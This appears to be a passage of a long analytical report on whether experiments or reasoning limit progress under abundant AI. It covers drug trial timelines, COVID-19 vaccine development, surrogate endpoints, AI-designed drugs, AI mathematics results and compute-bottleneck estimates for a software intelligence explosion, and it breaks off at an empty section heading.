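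Multiple discovery is also rarer than the famous cases suggest. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who cites estimates by the economist Matt Clancy of 2–3% for science and about 8% for inventions. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy finds that multiple discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know to be big and much less common for the rest. That makes sense, because more people work on problems they know to be important. On those problems, one more genius may bring the answer only a little sooner. According to the post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, nobody seems to have compiled a list of discoveries that no one else was close to making.

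### New instruments

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in the 1980s that a new instrument, rather than a new theory, often made a discovery possible. Galileo, for example, saw Jupiter's moons because he had a better telescope than other astronomers.

Krauss has since collected evidence for this on a larger scale. Of the 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, he classes 149, or 28%, as new methods or tools. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) traces the origins of over 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) finds that 23% of major discoveries since 1900 involved no experiment.

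*Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, about one in six of which reportedly involved chance. It argues that these lucky discoveries typically followed soon after a new tool, and that other researchers could have made them with the same tool. One of its examples is Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 with a discharge tube, a glass tube that carries an electric current through low-pressure gas. But physicists had already used such tubes for decades, so the delay came from failing to notice the rays. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed had even made an X-ray picture by accident without realising what it was.

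Almost every discovery uses some tool, so a list of discoveries and their tools can't show that the lack of a tool was what held each discovery back. We would also need to know how long each tool had existed before the discovery, and how many new tools led to no discovery. Krauss also counts statistics as a method, but Ronald Fisher developed modern statistics with little more than a calculator. In that case, better reasoning made experiments more informative.

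### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. They used the relation

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

For half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. They found a similar decline in other industries. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence, most of which supports their findings.

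This is what one would expect if experiments were the binding constraint, because extra researchers would mostly wait for results. But there are other explanations. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that people make the easy discoveries first. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random amount of effort needed to make it. Researchers came one after another, and each spent the same effort on the most valuable set of discoveries still available. On average the first achieved 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Nothing in this model has to wait for an experiment, yet progress per researcher still falls. (Chollet describes the fall as exponential, but his own figures drop by 61% and then by only 21%.)

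Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Larger fields may duplicate more work or recruit less able people. The choice of measure matters too, because Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of the number of transistors on a chip as equal progress, although the first doublings added thousands and recent ones added billions.

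Their data can't separate these explanations from slow experiments, because the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. That spending includes equipment and materials as well as salaries, so an industry that paid for more thinking would look the same as one that paid for more testing. Telling them apart would require knowing how much of the spending went to thinking and how much to testing, and how long researchers waited for results.

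### What history can't show

Historians and scientists picked most of these cases because they make good stories, so we can't use them to estimate how often discoveries wait for experiments. The selection also favors discoveries that waited for experiments, because those are easier to identify. Physicists knew they were waiting for evidence of the Higgs boson because they had already predicted it, but nobody can list the discoveries that are now waiting for an idea, since listing one would require having the idea. The evidence for some may already be published, as the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was before Einstein explained it. Historical examples therefore probably lead us to underestimate how much we could gain from better reasoning.

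All these researchers were also within the normal human range of ability. Cases where several people independently made the same discovery show that one brilliant person can often replace another, but they don't show what someone far more capable would have done with the same data. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, but checking a proof doesn't require waiting for an experiment, such as growing a culture.

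## How much of the time needed to develop a medicine can be removed?

Testing a new medicine takes longer than checking a mathematical proof because doctors have to give the medicine to people and see what happens. A medicine usually takes more than ten years to get from the first laboratory work to the pharmacy, but watching patients takes up only part of that time.

### From target to approval

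A project normally starts with a *target*, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it over several rounds and test its safety in animals. Trials in people then have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell it.

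| Stage | Average years | Share that moves on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | Rounds of making and testing compounds |
| Animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% | Dosing the animals, and paperwork |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% | Small groups dosed in turn, then planning |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% | Recruitment, treatment, then planning |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% | Recruitment, treatment and follow-up |
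| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% | Paperwork and queueing |

The first two rows come from a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, and the others come from the American trade group BIO's study of trials between 2011 and 2020. The rows add up to 16 years, a little more than the industry's usual figure of 10 to 15.

About 7.9% of programmes that entered phase 1 reached approval. In data up to 2023, the figure fell to 6.7%, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* Both figures count a drug as a separate programme for each disease a company tries it on. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted only each drug's first approval and found a rate of 14.3% at large companies.

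If AI eliminated the first two stages, 10.5 years would remain, so development would be only about 1.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require shortening the trials or the gaps between them.

Waiting for the body to respond takes up at most one of the more than three years of late-stage development for zasocitinib, a recent psoriasis pill. Takeda started its two main phase 3 trials in late 2023, reported in December 2025 that they had succeeded, and expects the FDA to decide by early 2027. The main measurement came after 16 weeks of treatment, and the trials followed patients to week 52. The remaining time goes to recruiting patients, analysing data, writing the application and waiting for the review.

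IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that clinical trials took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. It also reports that total development time is back at its longest of the past decade.

### Why weak drugs need long trials

To test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, doctors can give it to half the patients in a trial and a placebo to the other half, then count the heart attacks in each group. The *hazard* is the rate at which patients who haven't yet had a heart attack have one, and the *hazard ratio* is the hazard on the drug divided by the hazard on placebo. A drug that cuts the hazard by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8.

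Chance will make the two groups differ even if the drug does nothing. With equal groups, the standard error of the measured ln(hazard ratio) is about 2 ÷ √events. Statisticians normally call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance (80% *power*) of getting such a result, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting ln(hazard ratio) equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of events gives

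events needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The table applies this to a trial of 4,000 patients who all join on the same day, where 5% of those on placebo have a heart attack each year.

| Cut in the hazard | Events needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 26 years |
| 20% | 630 | 3.8 years |
| 30% | 250 | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 65 | 5 months |
| 80% | 12 | 5 weeks |

A drug that halves the hazard therefore needs about a tenth as many events as one that cuts it by a fifth. Amodei argues on this basis that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He points out that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and expects AI to find drugs with larger effects, which would be easier to prove.

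The formula covers only whether a drug works. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026) reports that in zasocitinib's two trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their skin by week 16, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. About ten patients per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda's application covers nearly 3,000 patients.

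Trials need this many patients partly to check for rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. To show that a drug kills fewer than one patient in a thousand, they need about 3,000 patients with no such deaths, however well the drug works.

Some harms also come late. An international guideline from 1994 asks companies to treat at least 100 patients for a year before they apply to sell a drug for long-term use in a disease that isn't life-threatening. That year is required however large the drug's effect is. Benefits can come late too. If a drug starts to prevent heart attacks only after a year, a five-month trial would miss that benefit.

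The formula also leaves out how long patients take to have the event. If only one patient in 200 on placebo had a heart attack each year, even the drug that halves the hazard would need over four years in the same trial.

In reply to Amodei, Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* uses osteoporosis, which weakens bones, as an example of how trials can be slow even when animal tests predict the human response well. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats without ovaries, which predict the human response so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

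Teslo was responding to Amodei's 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei speculated that with better drugs trials might take one year. Teslo objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She is right that a drug can be almost certain to pass and still need a long trial. But Amodei's original argument was about how strongly drugs work, which does affect the length of a trial. That argument is most convincing for diseases where patients get worse quickly, and least convincing for slow ones like osteoporosis.

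### The COVID-19 vaccines

The fastest development of a new kind of medicine so far took less than a year. These are the dates for Moderna's vaccine, all in 2020:

| Step | Finished on | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January | – |
| Moderna and US government scientists chose the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
| The first volunteer had an injection | 16 March | 63 |
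| The phase 3 trial started | 27 July | 133 |
| The first efficacy result came in | 16 November | 112 |
| The FDA authorised emergency use | 18 December | 32 |

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was authorised slightly earlier, in Britain on 2 December 2020 and in the United States on 11 December. The FDA did not fully approve Moderna's vaccine until January 2022.

The vaccine's two-day design relied on years of earlier laboratory work. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had already found two small changes that hold its spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine, and the scientists applied the same changes to the new virus. Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research* credits machine learning for the speed of the design but leaves out this earlier work. The design took two of the 342 days, so even an instant one would have barely shortened the total.

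Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies usually take in sequence. Moderna started its phase 3 trial while researchers were still following the volunteers from phases 1 and 2. Some animal studies ran alongside the first human trial. The US government paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the FDA began reviewing data before the application was complete. Most of these changes cost money but didn't weaken the evidence.

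The time the body takes to respond to the vaccine was not shortened. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so a volunteer's first 42 days contributed no data to it. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Moderna had planned its first analysis at 53 cases, but infections were rising so fast that it had 95, 90 of them in the placebo group. If there had been fewer infections that autumn, it would have taken longer to show that the same vaccine worked. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose.

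Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved these vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Even counting from the first injection, that would have left less than three weeks to collect cases after the first 42 days, with no earlier trial to choose the dose. Regulators could have met his schedule only by accepting weaker evidence than proof of protection, such as antibody levels. That might have been right in a pandemic, but it would have meant accepting more risk.

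*Human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers after giving them a vaccine or a placebo, could have removed the wait for infections. The volunteers would still have needed 42 days for the two doses and the immune response, plus perhaps two weeks of observation, so the trial would have taken eight weeks instead of sixteen. A trial started in late May, just after the first phase 1 results, could have shown by late July that the vaccine worked, nearly four months before the actual result.

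To do that, someone would have had to prepare a safe dose of virus during the spring. British researchers did not infect the first volunteer in a COVID-19 challenge study until March 2021. Of the 36 healthy young adults who took part, 18 developed an infection and none became seriously ill. A trial of that size would have shown little about rare side effects or about protection in the elderly, so a large safety trial would still have been necessary. The four months are therefore an upper limit, and regulators could have used them only by authorising the vaccine with less safety data.

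### Surrogate endpoints

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that stands in for the slow outcome doctors care about. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is a reliable one because the virus causes the disease. In the 1990s researchers found that drugs that lowered the amount of virus also delayed AIDS and death. Since then, companies have been able to show in 24 to 48 weeks that an HIV drug works, without waiting for patients to fall ill.

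Irregular heartbeats were a poor substitute for survival as a measure of whether a drug worked. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also made some patients' hearts stop. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

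Researchers have to show that when a treatment changes a surrogate, the outcome changes too. It isn't enough for the surrogate to predict who will die, because grey hair also predicts death, and dyeing it doesn't help people live longer. Researchers therefore need completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. The FDA accepted bone density measured by hip scans in December 2025. Teslo blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, little funding for work that would benefit everyone, and a slow and unclear official procedure. People could fix all of these problems.

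There was also a scientific reason for caution about relying on bone density. In a trial published in 1990, four years of sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35%, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere were about three times as common. The new bone was dense but weak. Bone density has predicted fractures well for most later drugs, but it could fail again for a drug with an entirely new mechanism.

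Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop, because shorter trials leave a company with more years of patent protection. A 2015 study of cancer research, which Teslo cites, found that about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers used short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Private investment was 112% higher for blood cancers. The study estimated that bringing treatments to market a year earlier would raise investment by 7 to 23%.

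### Ageing

Laboratory mice commonly live for two to three years, so a study of whether a drug lengthens their lives takes three or four years. A study that followed people from early adulthood to death would last longer than the careers of the researchers who started it.

A trial in older people would be much shorter. In the United States about 2% of 70-year-olds die within a year, and the rate rises by roughly 9% with each year of age. If 10,000 of them joined a trial of a drug that cut their death rate by 20% from the first day, the 630 deaths required by the formula would occur in a little over three years. With 40-year-olds, whose death rate is about a tenth as high, the same trial would take about 16 years. So researchers could find out fairly soon whether a drug helps older people, but not whether taking it from the age of 40 prevents ageing.

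Amodei guesses that ageing research most needs reliable biomarkers, measurements of ageing that stay accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve them. The best-known candidates are *ageing clocks*, formulas that estimate a person's biological age, often from chemical marks on DNA. Several predict fairly well which of two people of the same age is likely to die first. But nobody has yet shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their estimated biological age, and regulators have not accepted any clock as a surrogate for longer life.

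Different clocks also give different results. In the CALERIE trial, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. A 2023 analysis found that the diet slowed the pace of aging measured by one clock by 2 to 3% but had no significant effect on two others. Some clocks have given ages up to nine years apart when the same blood sample was measured twice, although newer versions are more consistent.

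The drug company Insilico Medicine (2026) says that six ageing clocks all showed a lower biological age in patients who took its lung drug rentosertib. Agreement among six clocks is stronger evidence than a result from one. But the patients had a serious lung disease, so the results may have reflected an improvement in the disease rather than slower ageing. The trial lasted 12 weeks, far too short to show whether anyone lived longer.

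### Better laboratory models

Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, argues that companies have concentrated on testing more candidates when they needed tests that better predict what happens in people. In 2012 he and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this *Eroom's law*, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Over the same period, making and screening compounds became far faster and cheaper.

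In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation. A company ranks its candidates with a laboratory model, such as cells in a dish or a sick mouse, and takes the best into human trials. What matters is the correlation ρ between a candidate's score in the model and how well it would do in patients. In a simple version with normally distributed quality,

average quality of the chosen drug = ρ × expected best score among N candidates

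Both are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected best score grows very slowly with N:

| | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.43 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the chosen drug as much as testing a thousand times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley similarly found that an increase of 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many.

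Their model can also explain why the decline lasted so long. Where a laboratory model predicts well, companies find good drugs and then have less reason to keep working on the disease. Tests in mice with bacterial infections, for example, predicted the effect of antibiotics very well. Over time the industry is left with diseases like Alzheimer's, whose models predict badly. This explanation fits the history, though stricter regulation and competition from cheap older drugs probably contributed too, as Scannell's 2012 paper argued.

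If Scannell is right, an AI that only designs more molecules will help little. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* argues similarly that most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets, but the targets are wrong. An AI that chose better targets would be much more valuable. There is some evidence that this is possible, since a 2024 analysis found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease.

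Virtual cells might eventually also raise ρ, if they can predict responses they weren't trained on. Teslo thinks AI systems first need much more data from small early trials in people, because most of these systems learn mainly from data on cells and animals. If so, their improvement would depend on how fast those trials can run.

### Drugs designed with AI

Drug companies say that AI has already shortened the laboratory stages. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, Novartis reports that the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. That cuts the total from 64 weeks to about 12, with slightly more of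 the gain coming from fewer rounds than from faster ones. These are the companies' own figures, but they concern finished candidates and not just throughput.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further than most drugs developed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, the company reported reaching a candidate for animal testing in 18 months, a step that usually takes at least five or six years.

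Rentosertib's phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could blow out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could blow out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was mainly designed to test safety. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the next trial, which will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

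The first volunteers took rentosertib in late 2021, so it would reach the market eight or nine years later. The treatment periods in phases 2a and 3 add up to only 64 weeks. Almost two years passed between the first phase 2a results in late 2024 and the first phase 3 patient. If phase 1 had taken six months, recruitment for each later trial and the final review six months each, and the gaps between trials three months each, the path from first volunteer to approval would have taken under four years, with the same patients treated for just as long. Few companies could recruit that quickly today, but nothing in human biology prevents it.

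AI may also raise the share of drugs that succeed. IQVIA found that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies recently passed phase 1, a higher share than for other drugs at similar companies. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and most failures come later. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, though the data is limited. A 2024 count found four successes out of ten, and with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some companies also work on well-understood targets, where any drug would have a better chance.

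No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Zasocitinib may become the first, though people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug because its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. CNA reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on the research team, doubts that regulators will approve these candidates any sooner than other drugs.

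Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, told the *Financial Times* that within ten years AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes the share of drugs that win approval will rise from 8% to 12%. A company would then need to take about eight candidates into trials for each approval, instead of twelve or thirteen. These gains are far smaller than the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei forecasts in five to ten years, but they would still be a large change for an industry whose productivity fell for decades.

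### What regulators have changed

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Draft guidance in December 2025 proposed letting companies shorten or skip the six-month monkey studies for many antibodies. This will save money and animals, but perhaps not much time, because companies often run the long animal studies during early human trials. The change would save time in the long run if the replacements, such as lab-grown human tissue, predicted human responses better than monkeys do.

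In January 2026 the FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let researchers combine a new trial's results with evidence from earlier trials and so recruit fewer patients. The next month its leaders announced that the default for approval would be one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. Companies often run their two main trials at the same time, as Takeda did, so dropping one saves time mainly when patients are hard to find.

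Faster reviews have a more direct effect. Under a scheme announced in June 2025, the FDA aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. If it could do this for every drug, average development time would fall by most of a year.

Starting trials sooner would also help. Since April 2026, new British rules have required a combined review by the regulator and an ethics committee, and sponsors of some lower-risk trials need only notify the regulator. Australia has long let most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them. Teslo would like the United States to copy Australia's approach, and says industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast.

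These reforms would matter more if AI produced many more drug candidates. Amodei told Patel he was worried that the approval process would "get jammed up", and he wants lighter rules for drugs whose benefits are obvious. Lighter rules would not provide more patients for trials, though. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and many of these programmes will need to recruit people with the same diseases.

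## What happens where experiments run on computers?

If slow experiments are what holds science back, fields without them should speed up first once intelligence becomes abundant. Mathematicians don't have to grow cultures or follow patients, and AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so both fields offer a rough test of the claim.

The test isn't clean, because mathematics is also easier than biology to train AI on. A computer can check many mathematical answers in seconds, so AI companies can train a model on huge numbers of problems and mark every attempt automatically. If mathematics speeds up before biology, that may be because mathematicians never wait for an experiment, or because AI is better at mathematics than at biology.

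### Record networks

Suppose an engineer wants to connect as many computers as possible, with at most three cables on each and at most two steps between any pair. The first computer can reach three others directly, and each of those can reach two more, so the network can't have more than 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 computers. A network of ten exists, so ten is the maximum. This is an example of the *degree-diameter problem*, and nobody knows the maximum for most larger numbers of cables and steps. People compete to find the largest network, and a computer can check each entry by counting steps.

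DeBardeleben examined the update log of a table that lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced 192 records and changed 80 of the 126 entries, so 112 of the new records beat ones set earlier that year. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and can't be used to show that AI was the cause. Counting records also gives equal weight to a network with one extra computer and one twice the size.

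A new record can be a small improvement. In an earlier case, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and tests them automatically, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which had stood for 56 years, needed 49.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians came to believe that arrangements based on square grids were close to the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics.

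OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of results, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one problem in eleven. Experiments did not hold up the unsolved problems, so something other than slow experiments can also stop a very fast reasoner.

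Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeBardeleben doesn't say how many, and those without one may contain errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier attempt at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that proofs for such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

Checking a proof can take much longer than producing it. Suppose half of the 722 manuscripts have no Lean proof, and an expert needs two weeks to check each of those. Checking all 361 would take 722 weeks, or about 14 years for one person. A model that wrote proofs ten times as fast would only increase the number of manuscripts waiting to be checked.

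Lean shortens the queue but can't replace all the experts' work. It confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints that two of the ten August results used earlier ideas without proper citation.

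DeBardeleben concludes that formalisation, independent review, correction and absorption into the mathematical record are now the limiting work. All of these are cognitive work, unlike the overnight wait for a bacterial colony to grow. A better AI could translate more proofs into Lean, search the literature for earlier ideas and explain the results. A model could also build on a Lean-checked theorem the same day, before any mathematician had read it. Machines needn't therefore produce new mathematics only as fast as people can read it, though reading speed does limit how fast people understand it.

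### Training runs

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Someone with a new way of selecting training data trains one model on the old selection and another on the new one, then compares their scores. The time needed is roughly

time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × calculations per chip per second)

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A small experiment of 10²¹ calculations would take about seven hours on 100 chips. A training run for a leading model might need 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would take about 87 days on 100,000 chips. The same chips could run 300,000 of the small experiments in that time.

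In Luuk's simulation, digital tests are a hundred times as fast as physical ones. That ratio fits small experiments, but large runs take longer than many laboratory experiments. More chips can shorten a run, but only up to a point, because the chips must keep exchanging results. For most AI research, then, the limit is throughput, which depends on how much *compute* (computing power) a company has.

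Sceptics argue that compute would soon become the limit on progress if AI systems took over the thinking. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, and each test uses compute. Better planning would make the tests more informative for a while, but new ideas get harder to find. Once planning could improve no further, progress on a fixed number of chips would slow down.

One reply is that researchers can test ideas on small models. They often rely on *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute grows. If the error is proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. A new method that cuts the error by 2% at every size is then worth as much as 1.5 times the compute, and a researcher can find that out from small runs.

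Testing a method on a small model works only if the method helps equally at every size. According to Hans Gundlach and colleagues, improved algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest ones. Over three years, that comes to a factor of 3.4 in small models and nearly 16 in the largest. A small test could therefore greatly understate a method's benefit or fail to detect it.

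Researchers can also run more experiments on the same chips by reducing the compute each one needs. AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. That is a small gain, but if training took half as much compute, the same chips could run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability.

### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Tom Davidson defends these replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips.

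He mainly disputes an argument from the research group Epoch AI, which applies the CES function to AI research using an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, taken from manufacturing. With that elasticity, if thinking and compute each make up half the cost of research, unlimited thinking could make progress only about six times as fast.

The share matters as much as the elasticity. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training leading models. The table shows the maximum speed-up with a fixed supply of compute for both shares, assuming compute makes up the rest of the cost.

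| Elasticity of substitution | Thinking is half of the cost | Thinking is a third of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 0.71 | 5.7x | 2.8x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 7.6x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x | 58x |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He points out that the economic estimates come from firms whose ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

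He adds that firms substitute more easily when they have years to reorganise, and that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days. AI can also improve in several ways, such as through better data or better tools around an existing model, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it limited all of them.

Davidson's most direct reason is less secure. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress less than ten times as fast, and rather implausible that they could make it less than 30 times as fast. He then chooses an elasticity consistent with those judgements. But the two sides disagree about the maximum speed itself, so a sceptic can accept a low one, as Davidson acknowledges. If thinking makes up a third of the total cost, an elasticity of 0.83 means progress can become at most 7.6 times as fast.

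Sceptics also say that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't raise that number, because the largest runs use them too. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments possible has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of these experiments was not an absolute limit on progress. It doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, since both chips and researchers multiplied during those years.

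Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Using a different measure, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

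### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much more compute per employee a company used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

They measured compute in two ways and got opposite answers. Counting all research compute gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

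The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company with a constant staff buys 400 times as much of it. The amount of compute rises far more than its price falls, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But if the company's largest model also needs 400 times as much compute to train, each near-frontier experiment costs 40 times as much as before, and the company still runs as many of them per researcher. The elasticity then appears to be zero, because the company didn't replace any of these expensive experiments with extra thinking.

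Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at each company, so in the second calculation the ratio of experiments to staff changes only with the number of staff. An Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year puts experiments at 90% of research and development compute and the final training of released models at 10%. The two figures may use different definitions of training, but Epoch's ratio of experiment compute to training compute is nine to one, far from the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

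If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, and they don't claim to know which of the two estimates is right.

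### How strong is the loop?

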